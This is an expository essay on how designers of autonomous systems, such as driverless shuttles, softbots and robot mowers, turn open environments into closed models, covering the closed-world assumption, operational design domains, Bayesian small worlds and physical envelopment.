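# Closed models of open environments for autonomous systems

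## What does it mean to close an open world?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for long stretches without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless cars, aircraft that fly themselves, warehouse robots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer network. Many of these systems work in surroundings that their designers did not build and cannot describe in full. A street, for instance, may contain almost anything. The designers still have to write a finite description of what the system can expect to meet, which properties of those things matter and how they change.

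The result is a closed model, a finite description with a fixed list of variables, their values and the ways they change. Closure is the decision to treat the open surroundings as if that description were complete. The statistician Leonard Savage used a related term, the small world, for a decision problem whose states, acts and consequences someone can list in advance. Closure has an exact form in logic, which dates from the 1970s, and a looser one in engineering. The logical form is easier to start with because short examples can show its drawbacks.

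### The unlisted flight

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline's database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. Someone looks for an entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, finds none, and concludes that the flight does not connect them. No entry states this conclusion. It depends on an extra rule, the closed-world assumption, which says that whatever the database neither records nor implies is false. Without that rule, the open-world assumption applies, and whether the flight connects the two cities is unknown.

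Reiter's second example shows why the rule is useful. A school has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Asked who does not teach B, a person reading the table would answer c and d. The open-world reading gives no names, because no entry states that c or d does not teach B. To get the expected answer under that reading, someone would have to store the eight pairings that do not hold as well as the four that do. That is manageable here, but in most domains negative facts far outnumber positive ones, so Reiter left them out and inferred them from the absence of the corresponding positive facts.

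Reiter acknowledged that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". A school clerk who does not know whether a teaches C can no longer leave the entry blank, because a blank now means no. *Propositions and Inference*, a textbook chapter, also calls the rule the complete knowledge assumption, which is perhaps a clearer name. Reiter thought the presumption was warranted in most applications. It is reasonable for a flight timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist and its list therefore matches the facts unless somebody makes a clerical mistake. Nobody has that kind of control over what will appear on a street.

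The closed-world rule can also fail when nothing unexpected happens outside the database. Suppose a database contains only the statement "A or B". This statement implies neither A nor B, so the rule adds "not A" and "not B", and the three statements contradict each other. This happens even if "A or B" is true, because the rule cannot leave A and B undecided.

Partial knowledge of this sort is common. In another of Reiter's examples, everybody is in one of two cities, and the database gives the exact city for only two of the four people. Under the open-world reading, the answer for each of the others is "one city or the other", which is true and may be useful. Under the closed rule, each of them is in neither city, which contradicts the statement that everybody is in one. A camera system that reports "a pedestrian or a cyclist" produces a statement of the same form.

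Reiter found that the contradiction cannot arise in a large class of databases, called Horn databases, if they are consistent before closure. They may hold plain facts ("flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver") and rules ("every flight from Boston to Los Angeles serves a meal"), but no statement that one of several things is true without saying which. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. A timetable that omits a real flight can be consistent, but closing it leads to the false conclusion that the flight does not exist.

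### Unlisted things, and closing one part only

The answer "c and d" also assumed that the school has no fifth teacher. Logicians call this domain closure, the assumption that the only objects that exist are the ones the description names. It differs from the closed-world assumption, which rules out unlisted facts about known objects. Reiter's paper includes domain closure because each type of thing, such as "city", comes with a list of its members.

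*Open-Ended Domain Model for Continual Forward Search HTN Planning*, by Off and Zhang, gives an example that shows why unlisted facts and unlisted things need separate names. A robot is looking for a red mug. Its model contains one mug, Bob's, which is in the kitchen, and contains nothing about colours. Bob's mug might be red, which would be an unlisted fact about a listed thing, or there might be a red mug somewhere else, which would be an unlisted thing. But Bob's mug can't be in the office, because it is in the kitchen and a mug can be in only one room at a time. A program that relies on the closed-world assumption can't derive that there is a red mug or that Bob's mug is in the office, so it returns the same result for both. The robot therefore can't tell from the result whether the answer is no or whether it should go and look.

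For reasons like this, *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption* (Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas) describes the open-world reading as generally necessary in most realistic robotics applications. But a fully open reading also causes problems, because a program that can never conclude "there are no more" can never finish a job such as "protect all the files in this folder".

Local closure is a compromise that treats one part of the knowledge as complete and leaves the rest open. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner that uses it for a "softbot", a software robot that carried out tasks on a UNIX computer. The softbot keeps one store of facts, each marked true or false, and a second store that records the areas in which the first is complete. When it runs the command that lists every file in a directory, it adds the files to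 the first store and notes in the second that it has them all. To check a statement later, the softbot looks in the first store. If the statement is missing there, the softbot treats it as false if the second store covers the matter, and as unknown otherwise.

Another of their airline examples shows the benefit. A user wants an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The softbot contacts the airline and finds no such fare. If it has a record that the airline's information covers all of the airline's flights, it can stop searching. Without that record, it has to go on to the travel agents, and it may contact the same agent more than once because some appear in several directories under several telephone numbers. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997), a later journal article on the method, describes closed-world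 inference as an essential component of many planning algorithms.

Local closure can also be lost. If the softbot compresses a file, that file's length becomes unknown, so the softbot no longer has closure on the lengths of all files in the directory. Moving a new file into the directory may have the same effect. Moving a file out preserves closure, because the softbot still has the lengths of the remaining files.

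This version is attractive because the softbot performs an action that gives it complete information, rather than assuming it has it. For the guarantee to hold, Golden and colleagues suppose that whatever the softbot has recorded is correct, though incomplete, and that no hidden outside event makes the record wrong. In effect, they assume that the world changes more slowly than the softbot plans and acts. They call this the standard assumption, and mention that the actual softbot relaxes it by giving its beliefs expiry dates. All this is fairly reasonable for a directory on a computer, but a street has no command that lists its contents.

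### From databases to roads

Engineers usually speak of a system's context where logicians speak of a domain. The case study *Setting AI in context* (2022) collects definitions of context, including one from computing that defines it as any information that can characterise the situation of an entity. Other researchers have added the environment in which the system operates, its own capabilities, the beliefs and intentions of the people around it, and change over time. Because the computing definition admits any information, the list has no natural end.

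Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, identify two features of an open context. The surroundings have infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects, so nobody can formally specify them all. They also change over time, so things no one has seen before may appear suddenly, perhaps after the product is on sale. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) includes changes that the autonomous system itself causes among the sources of "unknown unknowns". If pedestrians learn that a driverless vehicle always brakes for them, they may start to walk in front of it.

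Designers of automated vehicles respond by limiting where and when the vehicle drives. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of stated conditions under which an automated system is meant to work. The 2018 definition from the engineering body SAE includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. An ODD might include only dry motorways in daylight.

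In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) connect this practice with the logical idea. They argue that road traffic is basically an open world in which almost anything can happen at any time. They describe writing an ODD, together with a strategy for detecting and responding to the objects and events inside it, as an "attempt to convert the originally open world into an axiomatic closed world". The attempt rests on a set of assumptions that are, in their words, "hopefully" explicit. The ODD's boundary determines which objects and events the vehicle has to handle. If the ODD contains no railway crossings, for example, the designers can leave out trains and barriers.

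Like local closure, an ODD claims completeness for one region and makes no claim about the rest. The softbot based its claim on a listing of the directory, whereas the vehicle's designers study the road, probably with care, and then assert that their description is sufficient. According to Nolte and colleagues, a smaller ODD lowers the risk in that assertion but does not remove it, since the assumptions about the boundary and about what happens inside it may be false. The one exception they allow, with a "maybe", is a design so cautious in all its predictions and decisions that it would compromise mobility.

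An ODD is also limited in how much detail it can contain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) uses the example of a single intersection. Designers can describe its traffic and road layout, but adding more detail eventually means specifying the distribution of pixels in a camera image, which is impossible because the combinations are practically infinite. An ODD is therefore a coarse description, and two scenes that fit the same part of it may give the software quite different input.

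### A campus shuttle

In this invented example, a university wants a small driverless shuttle to carry people around its campus, and its designers write down the following:

| Item | What the designers write down (all invented) |
|---|---|
| Route | One fixed loop of 2.4 km with six stops, including one junction with a public road |
| Speed | At most 20 km/h |
| Conditions | 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., no snow or ice |
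| Expected road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, delivery vans, the campus's own maintenance vehicles |
| Recorded for each road user | Kind, position, speed, direction |
| Situations | 40 scenario types, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van" |

A scenario type is a class of situations that differ only in parameter values, such as the pedestrian's speed and distance from the shuttle. The first three rows are the ODD. All six rows together form the closed model, or at least its beginnings. The shuttle also has to contain some version of this model because, as *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* points out, an autonomous system will in many if not most cases need its own abstraction of its surroundings to guide its decisions.

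Once the table is full, the university has a finite model. This is useful because engineers can work through 40 scenario types but not an endless supply. However, any list becomes finite when its designers stop adding to it, and these designers could have stopped at 12.

The model is complete if its entries cover every situation that arises on the campus loop and matters to the shuttle's task. A change on campus can therefore make the model incomplete even if nobody edits it. For example, if a hire company leaves fifty electric scooters by the library and people ride them on the loop, the model becomes incomplete because scooter riders are not among the five expected road users.

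A model is correct if what it states is true, so it can be incorrect even if the list is complete. For example, if the designers include pedestrians on the list but write that they never move faster than 2 metres per second, the model is incorrect because people can run faster than that.

People confuse these properties partly because closing an incomplete description makes it incorrect. As long as the designers read their table openly, the missing scooters are only a gap. Once they close it, the table implies that there are no scooters on the loop, which is false. The shuttle's software might then have to sort every road user into one of five kinds, so it would classify a scooter rider as a "pedestrian" or "cyclist" and predict the rider's path accordingly.

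Poddey and colleagues hold that a model of an open context can only be sufficiently complete and correct for a certain purpose in a given context. What belongs on the list also depends on the machine. Metal structures along a road may matter a lot to a vehicle that relies on radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to a vehicle with no sensor that responds to it. If the university later fits its shuttle with a thermal camera, the designers will have to repeat the process and look for things that are warm.

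## When can an open situation be treated as closed?

The designers of the campus shuttle can always finish their table of road users and scenario types, but finishing it doesn't settle whether they may act as though it were complete. Decision theorists faced the same question in the 1950s, when they tried to define rational choice for a person who doesn't know what will happen. Savage developed the most influential definition, but he thought it would be absurd to apply it outside a small world.

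### Looking before leaping

Savage's book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) contrasts two proverbs. "Look before you leap" tells a person to plan for everything that might happen, while "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" tells her to leave some of the thinking for later. Savage built his theory on the first, but he pointed out that anyone who followed it literally would have to choose a detailed policy today for the rest of her life. He added that nobody can plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

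In the theory, a state is one way the world might turn out, a consequence is what then happens to the person, and an act links every state to a consequence. For example, the act "hold the picnic outdoors" links the state "rain" to wet sandwiches. Savage proved that if a person's choices among acts are consistent in certain ways, she behaves as though she had given each state a probability and each consequence a value, and picked the act with the highest average value. When she learns something new, she updates her probabilities with Bayes' rule, which is why the theory is called Bayesian decision theory.

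Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reconstructs Savage's account of where the probabilities come from. A decision-maker called Alice starts with only gut feelings. For every possible course of events, she asks herself what she would believe after living through it. These imagined later beliefs will probably clash, so she adjusts them until they fit together. A single set of starting probabilities can summarise them all only after this adjustment. On this account, Alice does the hard thinking before she first uses Bayes' rule, which is a book-keeping tool that saves her from having to remember everything she has worked out.

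Alice can do this only if she can list in advance everything she might learn, which is why Savage's world has to be small. In a large world, something will eventually happen whose implications she never considered. Binmore thinks she would then be foolish to keep updating mechanically instead of stopping to think again. More effort beforehand would help only up to a point. Binmore says nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that speeds close to that of light do not simply add up.

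Savage's rules also don't guarantee that Alice's beliefs are accurate. The shuttle's designers could give consistent probabilities to their five kinds of road user and still be wrong about scooters. Bayesians often reply with theorems showing that a person's probabilities converge on the true ones as data accumulate, whatever she believed at the start. But Binmore notes that these theorems need a finite set of states, each with a starting probability above zero. A state missing from the list effectively has a probability of zero, and because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, no amount of data can raise it.

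The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has turned this distinction into a practical rule about computers, the stable-world principle. Roughly, complex algorithms do well in well-defined situations that stay the same, and much less well elsewhere. *Psychological AI* calls a small world with known probabilities, such as a lottery, a situation of risk, and one with unknown probabilities a situation of ambiguity. It reserves the word uncertainty for large worlds, where the set of states is imperfectly known or changes in unexpected ways. Gigerenzer points out that large amounts of data allow good predictions in astronomy but did not allow prediction of the financial crisis of 2008. In an interview published by the AI company Fractal, he describes a stable situation as one in which tomorrow is likely to be the same as today.

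*Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* mentions that some people call this the closed-world principle. It concerns change over time, unlike Reiter's rule, which concerns unlisted facts. The paper, which is about medicine, also distinguishes stability from structure. A structured task has a single best solution that somebody could in principle find. Doctors often work without either, since the evidence is incomplete and the right treatment may depend on what the patient prefers. Driverless cars face a milder version of this problem. Even on a street where nothing unexpected happened, people would disagree about how long a car should wait for someone hesitating at the kerb.

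The stable-world principle is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't specify how stable the world must be. Even a perfectly stable process can have a heavy tail, where many rare events together have substantial probability but past data contain few of them.

### A state called "something else"

Bayesians can respond to a list of states that may be incomplete by adding one more, "something else", which covers whatever the others leave out. Philosophers call this the catch-all. It makes the list complete by definition, and its probability is above zero, so the convergence theorems seem to apply again.

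To see whether it works, suppose the shuttle's designers give "something else" a starting probability of ε, and give the listed kinds of road user the remaining 1 − ε. The camera then records some observation. By Bayes' rule,

P(something else | observation) = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)b)

where *a* is the probability of that observation if the object is something else, and *b* is its probability if the object is one of the listed kinds. The designers can estimate *b*, because they know how pedestrians and cyclists look and move. To estimate *a*, they would have to know how an unspecified thing looks and moves.

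The choice of *a* greatly affects the result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ε is 0.001 and the camera records an upright figure gliding at 18 km/h without pedalling, for which *b* is 0.0001. If *a* is also 0.0001, the probability of "something else" stays at 0.1%. If *a* is 0.01, it rises to 9%, and if *a* is 0.1, it reaches 50%. The closed model gives no reason to prefer any of these values over the others.

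If a designer tried to be neutral by treating every possible camera image as equally likely under "something else", the shuttle would become more confident that a scooter rider was a pedestrian. Nearly all possible images are random specks, so a picture of any recognisable object would be strong evidence against the catch-all. Binmore objects to neutral starting points in general because they take the set of states as given when that set is in doubt.

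The consequence is at least as hard to fill in. Suppose that an emergency stop always carries a loss of 1 unit, for the jolt to the passengers, and that driving on carries no loss if the object is of a listed kind. With "something else" at 9%, driving on is the better choice only if the loss in that state would be less than about 11 units. But the catch-all includes both a plastic bag, where the loss from hitting it is zero, and a child on a scooter, where the loss might be a million. In Savage's theory, an act has to link each state to one definite consequence. "Something else" doesn't meet that requirement, so it is an unsorted collection of states rather than a single state.

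Binmore proposes that Alice might respond to a surprise by refining her list to include the new events. She keeps her old probabilities for the old events and gives each new event a lower and an upper probability. The lower probability is that of the largest old event that fits inside the new event, and the upper probability is that of the smallest old event that contains it. Suppose the shuttle's old model gave 70% to pedestrians, 20% to cyclists and 10% to vehicles, and that the software would have recorded any scooter rider as a pedestrian or a cyclist. No old event fits inside "scooter rider", so the lower probability is 0. The smallest old event that contains it is "pedestrian or cyclist", so the upper probability is 90%.

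That range is justified, but it is too wide to be much use on a road. Binmore suggests judging a gamble by some average of the two figures. With equal weights, an arithmetic average gives 45%, while a geometric average, which he finds more attractive for other reasons, gives 0. The old model contains very little information about scooters, and a better formula can't add to it.

The catch-all can still be useful if some act is tolerable whatever the "something else" turns out to be. Stopping may well be such an act at 20 km/h on an empty stretch of the loop. The designers then need to know only that the worst result of stopping is mild, which they can learn mostly by studying the shuttle. They don't need a value for *a* or a list of everything the state might contain. Stopping is riskier at the junction with the public road, where a lorry may be coming up behind.

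### Which features matter

Poddey and colleagues question an assumption made so far, that designers know what sort of thing belongs on the list and leave items off only for lack of time or imagination. They describe a triangle of purpose, context and realisation. The purpose might be driverless driving on a motorway, the context German motorways in daytime, and the realisation the machine built for the job. They hold that nobody can state any of the three completely, and that a statement of one depends on the other two.

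A system's purpose is open as well as its context, because what people write down differs from what they mean. Passengers could probably agree on whether the shuttle should have waited for a particular man running towards the stop, but they can't list all such cases beforehand. The specification therefore ends up with something like "drive considerately", which engineers will interpret differently in different situations. The realisation is also uncertain, because a complex machine's behaviour results from the interplay of its parts and may surprise the people who built it.

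The corners of the triangle affect one another. Roadside metal, for example, matters to a vehicle with radar. A team that replaces the radar with cameras may be able to drop the metal from its description, but it will have to add low sun and dirty lenses. Poddey and colleagues also allow a team without a thermal sensor to ignore heat, but only if the heat doesn't disturb the equipment in some other way. So no collection of driving data is representative in itself, because recordings that capture everything relevant to a radar-based car may miss much of what interferes with a camera.

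This puts designers in a circle. They need to know the relevant features to design the machine, and they need the machine to know which features are relevant. In practice they go round several times, starting with a guess. Each step, from the world to a description, from the description to requirements and from requirements to code, rests on assumptions, and many of these are unstated. If an assumption fails, even temporarily, the result of that step no longer corresponds to what it stands for. Poddey and colleagues call this mismatch the deductive gap. (The name is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to models that people build up from observations.)

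A system can have a serious deductive gap and pass all its tests. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it does what people need. The shuttle may satisfy every line of a specification that leaves out scooters. Test designers also tend to work from the same description as system designers. If the model assumes that pedestrians never exceed 2 metres per second, and the simulation contains only such pedestrians, the tests can't show whether the shuttle would hit someone who runs. Poddey and colleagues call the resulting evidence a misleading argument and consider it much worse than no evidence, presumably because a team with no evidence knows it has work to do.

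*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a team checking a robotic arm designed to grasp debris in space. The team wrote down 20 requirements about matters such as choosing a grasping point and avoiding collisions. Some of them appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical rig then revealed hardware limits that the simulation had not shown. The list of outside events was short, but there was still a gap because the description of the arm itself was incomplete.

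Adding detail later doesn't repair an early omission. Engineers usually develop each level of a design only from the level above it, so a feature left out near the top cannot appear further down. The shuttle's designers could divide "pedestrian" into adults, children and wheelchair users, and divide those again by age and speed, but none of these categories would include scooters. To add scooters, they would have to go back to the level where they chose the five kinds of road user.

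Descriptions of what actions do raise a similar difficulty. The designers might write that if the shuttle brakes at 20 km/h, it stops within 5 metres (an invented figure). This is true provided that the brakes work, the road is dry, the tyres are sound, the slope is gentle, nobody has spilled sand there, and so on. No finite list of preconditions guarantees that an action succeeds, which the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars, rowlocks, oars that fit the rowlocks, and an endless list of further conditions. McCarthy's practical remedy was to assume that nothing prevents the action except the obstacles that the description mentions or implies, which treats the list of obstacles as closed.

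Poddey and colleagues give a reason not to make the list as long as possible. A longer and more explicit description is harder to understand, which adds to the difference between what the developers believe about their system and what it really does. Poddey and colleagues therefore aim for a balance between what to spell out and what to leave general. They also drop the goal of a perfectly valid system, one that carries no risk, and settle for one that carries no unreasonable risk and tolerates some error in its own description.

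### Four places compared

None of these writers offers a checklist, but their arguments lead to much the same conditions. Treating a situation as closed is reasonable to the extent that the relevant variables are few and known, the process that produces events is stable, someone or something can detect departures from the description, and what the description omits does little harm. The table applies these conditions to four machines, with rough judgements.

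| Machine and place | Few, known variables | Stable process | Noticeable departures | Harmless omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lift in an office building | Mostly | Mostly, though parts wear | Mostly | Partly |
| Robot mower on a fenced solar farm | Mostly | Mostly, with the seasons | Partly | Mostly |
| Driverless car on a city street | No | No | Often not | No |

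Chess can be treated as closed because its rules fix what a position is and which moves are legal, and nothing outside them can happen on the board. Binmore says that a game counts as a small world in Savage's sense "almost by definition". Savage himself used chess as an example of something his theory couldn't handle, because there are far too many possible games for a player to examine them all before moving. But closure depends only on the variables, which are few and known to everybody. The enormous number of states makes the search large, which is a computational problem that computers have handled rather well.

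Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, distinguishes constitutive rules from rules that limit an existing activity. The rules of chess are constitutive because they generate all the acceptable moves and no others. The rules of football only limit how people kick a ball, which they could already do in countless ways. Because the chess rules are constitutive, the program AlphaZero could produce its own data by playing against itself. In nine hours it played 44 million training games, compared with roughly 6.3 million games in a standard encyclopedia of openings drawn from the whole history of chess. Data for football or traffic can't be produced this way, because nobody has rules that generate everything a player or cyclist might do.

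A lift is almost as closed as chess because its builders made nearly everything it deals with. It travels along one line between known floors, and walls keep the rest of the building out of its way. Door contacts and a load sensor detect the most common departures from the model, and stopping is usually safe, though unpleasant for passengers. The exceptions come in through the doors. For example, a dog may be in the lift while its owner is still in the corridor, holding a lead so thin that a door sensor can miss it.

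The fenced solar farm is a more natural setting, but it is less clear that it can be treated as closed. The panels stand in known rows and the fence keeps the public out, so a slow mower mostly encounters grass, posts and the occasional technician. It will also encounter rabbits, hail damage and a cable left in the grass. The owner could probably accept a mower that handles these badly, as long as it stops when its blades jam. If dry grass might catch fire, the mower's mistakes can no longer be called "mostly harmless", and the owner has to reconsider whether to treat the farm as closed.

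A city street fails every test for being treated as closed. New kinds of vehicle appear, roadworks come and go, and software that must assign each object to a listed class may give no sign when an object fits none of them. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, points to two crashes in 2018 in which cars under automated control killed a passenger and a pedestrian.

Meeting one condition can partly make up for not meeting another. Robbins imagines feeding the Go-playing program AlphaGo live video from security cameras all over the world. Its model of its surroundings would be badly wrong, but it could still only suggest legal Go moves. Harmless outputs can make up for almost complete ignorance of the inputs. The campus shuttle's low speed also limits the harm it can do, although at 20 km/h it can still injure someone seriously.

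Poddey and colleagues recommend detecting departures from the model with assumption monitors, which are checks designed not to rely on the model and to raise an alarm when one of its assumptions fails. Without these monitors, they argue, a harmful mismatch between the model and the environment is discovered only through a serious loss. A harmless mismatch is also a problem, because ordinary tests will seem to confirm the wrong model, and a later change in the surroundings or in what society tolerates may make the mismatch harmful without anybody noticing.

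### Changing the surroundings

A place that fails the conditions can be changed. In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work, and Floridi uses "envelopment" to mean building such a space around a machine. His favourite example is the dishwasher. Manufacturers build a waterproof box with racks rather than a humanoid robot that washes dishes at a sink as people do. The owner puts the plates in the racks, so the machine can spray hot water where the plates are without having to recognise them.

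Floridi distinguishes a task's difficulty, which is the skill it takes, from its complexity, which is the number of steps and the amount of memory it takes. Tying shoelaces is difficult but not complex, and washing a great many dishes is the reverse. He argues that machines handle complexity far better than difficulty, so the way to automate a difficult task is to rearrange things until it becomes complex but easy. A team in Madrid built TEO, an 80 kg humanoid robot that can iron a shirt if somebody lays it on the board. Floridi doubts that ironing will be automated this way and expects something more like a box that takes in wrinkled clothes. His claim about skill may become outdated as robots improve, but the box will probably still be cheaper than a humanoid robot.

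Envelopment creates the conditions of closure where they were missing. The dishwasher's walls reduce the number of variables, keep the surroundings stable, and contain the hot water if something goes wrong. Floridi finds a driverless shuttle plausible at an airport, which is highly controlled, but he doesn't expect a driverless school bus in his own village, where the driver has to cope with country roads, snow and a lack of signal. The campus shuttle falls somewhere between these because it follows a fixed loop, like the airport shuttle, but students walk wherever they please.

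Robbins lists five things people must know about a machine to build an envelope for it: its training data, inputs, boundaries, function and outputs. People can use the training data to work out where a system is likely to fail. Programs that detect skin cancer, for example, do poorly on dark skin if their developers trained them mostly on pictures of fair skin. Inputs are the combinations of data that the machine's sensors or code can take in. Boundaries are the situations the machine can encounter. A robot vacuum cleaner is confined to one floor of a home, so its owner can walk round and check for hazards. A robot that guides a blind person outdoors has no such limit, so nobody can check everything it will encounter.

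Function and outputs are easy to confuse. The function of a driverless car is to get from one place to another, while its outputs are each turn, swerve and application of the brakes. People need to know the function to judge whether the machine works, and the outputs to judge what it might do to them. Robbins's purpose in all this is to make opaque software acceptable. He discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice patterns suggest a cardiac arrest. Nobody can explain how it decides, but it has only two outputs. A false alarm may send an ambulance for nothing, and in his view a missed case leaves the caller no worse off than without the program. (This holds only if the operator doesn't relax because the program is silent.)

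A large machine may fail this test even if its parts pass. Robbins mentions a program that counts the people inside a car from a picture. Its input, output, boundary and function are all clear. But passengers and pedestrians are exposed to the car's movements, so he insists on evaluating the car as a whole, which has no envelope. He concludes that using a machine is unethical if its envelope is too hard or too costly to build, and gives driverless cars as an example.

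That conclusion seems too strong. The envelope is one way to satisfy the conditions, and a cautious machine that notices its own errors may satisfy them in part on an ordinary street. Floridi and Robbins also wrote before companies opened driverless taxi services to the public on streets that nobody rebuilt for them. A narrower point remains persuasive, which is that if the surroundings stay open, the machine itself has to satisfy whatever conditions the envelope would have satisfied.

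Driverless metros are the clearest large-scale case. The trains run on their own track, and many lines have platform-edge doors that open only when a train is standing behind them. Anyone can step off the pavement into a street, but the platform doors prevent almost all situations in which the control system would have to handle a person on the line. Engineers therefore didn't need a better way to detect people on the track.

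Warehouses follow the same pattern, but with a weaker boundary. Floridi cites Amazon's robotic shelves, for which the company designed the entire building to suit the robots. But people usually still work in such buildings, and they are the hardest thing there to predict. The report by Farrell and colleagues describes a robotics competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology organises in a simulated warehouse, with a floor robot, a robot that hangs from a ceiling gantry and four automatic vehicles. The envelope had removed most sources of surprise except the human operator, whom one research team dealt with by testing a monitor that checks the operator's distance from the gantry robot while the system runs.

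An environment can't be treated as closed just because the public is kept out. In another case from Farrell and colleagues, a team studied a drone that inspects mine tunnels so that people don't have to enter them. No passer-by will get in its way, but satellite positioning doesn't work there, the drone may lose its signal, and hitting a wall or equipment could in the worst case start a fire or an explosion. Some of the variables are well controlled, but omissions from the model can do great harm, so the team concentrated on making failures tolerable by having the drone retrace its route and land safely. Farrell and colleagues still list modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges for the field.

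### Who has to adapt?

An envelope around a road would inconvenience people far more than one around a dishwasher. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, had already warned that technologies may shape our surroundings and "constrain us to adjust to them", sometimes because the technologies won't work otherwise. Robbins describes a fully enveloped road, where signs and lane markings would send signals to the cars, and human drivers, pedestrians and cyclists would all have to be kept off it. People who couldn't afford a driverless car might be left with crumbling roads as the money went elsewhere. If the system came to depend on sensors that people carry in their bodies, it could not detect anyone who refused one for privacy reasons.

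The usual reply is that people have always had to make such adjustments for transport. Railways took strips of land, fenced them off and made everyone else wait at the crossings. Cars pushed pedestrians off the roadway and onto pavements, and children now learn early to stop at the kerb. Most people accept these arrangements and benefit from them, so a further adjustment for driverless vehicles would continue an old practice.

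The history is accurate but doesn't fully support the reply. It shows that people can adapt, but it is little help in judging whether a particular adaptation is worth the burden or whether that burden falls on the right people. Railways also carried many passengers while taking up only a narrow strip of ground, whereas a city has many streets, and people live and shop on them. Robbins's position is more useful. He wants designers to work out what envelope a machine would need before anyone introduces it, so that the people who would live with it can still decide it isn't worth having.

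The university could apply this to its loop by building a fence with gates, which would keep most pedestrians out of the shuttle's path and make its table of road users nearly accurate. If 3,000 people a day now cross the loop wherever they like, and each would lose two minutes walking to a gate, they would lose 100 hours a day in total (these figures are also invented). The shuttle would have to save its passengers more than that for the fence to save time overall, and many of the people walking to the gates would never ride it.

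## How is a finite model of the surroundings built?

Suppose the university decides against the fence. Its designers then have to close the loop by description alone, and the table they drew up earlier is only a rough version of the model they need. To make it usable by a computer, they choose attributes, fix the values each attribute can take, write the ODD specification, divide the traffic into scenario types, set ranges for the parameters and cut those ranges into bands. Each step makes the description more usable but discards some information about the surroundings.

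### Attributes, values and a specification

An attribute is a property of the surroundings that can take different values, such as rain or road type. Designers usually start from public taxonomies of attributes. The international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), sorts attributes into three groups. Scenery elements stay in one place, environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connection, and dynamic elements, including the vehicle itself, move. A lifting bridge counts as scenery because its state changes but its location doesn't. The standard divides each group further. Scenery, for example, includes the drivable area, which includes its surface, edges and lane markings. BSI's *PAS 1883* (2025), from the British standards body, gives guidance on applying the taxonomy.

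Choosing attributes means leaving out every other property. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the example of asphalt, which some standards might include because it affects handling and others might omit as too fine a detail. The shuttle's designers might leave out the type of asphalt, probably rightly, but also the colour of people's clothes and whether it is exam week. ISO lets users add their own attributes, and accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs where the vehicle will operate.

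The designers then fix the values. For rain these might be none, light, moderate and heavy, with a measured threshold between each pair. ISO's example is a vehicle that can handle only light rain, below 2.5 millimetres an hour. Its specification has to state that figure, because "rain" alone would include heavier rain. The threshold discards differences of degree, so rain at 2.4 millimetres an hour is inside the ODD and rain at 2.6 is outside it, although the two are nearly the same.

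Computers need an operational design domain (ODD) with sharp boundaries. OpenODD is a machine-readable format for specifying ODDs. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025 (ASAM, 2025). ASAM's earlier concept document for the format required every situation to be classified as either inside or outside the ODD, even in uncertain cases.

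Shakeri states the construction formally. Let the attributes be A₁ to Aₙ, and let D₁ to Dₙ be the sets of values they can take. The operational domain, or OD, is the set of all ways to give every attribute one value:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

A specification is a finite set of conditions on the attributes, and the ODD is the part of the operational domain that satisfies it:

ODD = { x in OD : x satisfies the specification }

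Shakeri's example is a vehicle that may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians present, at up to 60 km/h. If there are three road types and pedestrians are either present or absent, those two attributes give six combinations, and only one satisfies the specification. At any moment the vehicle is at one point of the operational domain, and monitoring the ODD means checking whether that point satisfies the conditions. Conditions can also link attributes, as in an ISO example where a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h when it is dry and at 40 km/h in rain.

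The formal version also shows the limits of checking a specification for completeness. A program can confirm that the specification contains a decision on every attribute in the taxonomy, but not that the taxonomy contains every attribute that matters. ASAM therefore treats completeness as relative to the chosen taxonomy, which can never itself be complete.

### Attributes that nobody mentions

Shakeri's example specification doesn't mention rain, so someone has to decide whether the vehicle may drive in any rain or in none. Shakeri makes the permissive assumption that an unmentioned attribute may take any value. Under the restrictive assumption, the specification allows only what it lists. ASAM illustrates the difference with a blank specification, which allows everything in the taxonomy in permissive mode and nothing in restrictive mode.

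Two engineers who assume different defaults could build different vehicles from the same specification. The shuttle's specification rules out snow and ice but doesn't mention fog. Under the permissive default, the shuttle runs on foggy mornings, so the designers need sensors that work in fog and tests to show that they do. Under the restrictive default, it stays in the depot on those mornings until somebody adds fog to the list of permitted conditions. The designers can buy cheaper sensors under this default, but the university loses some service.

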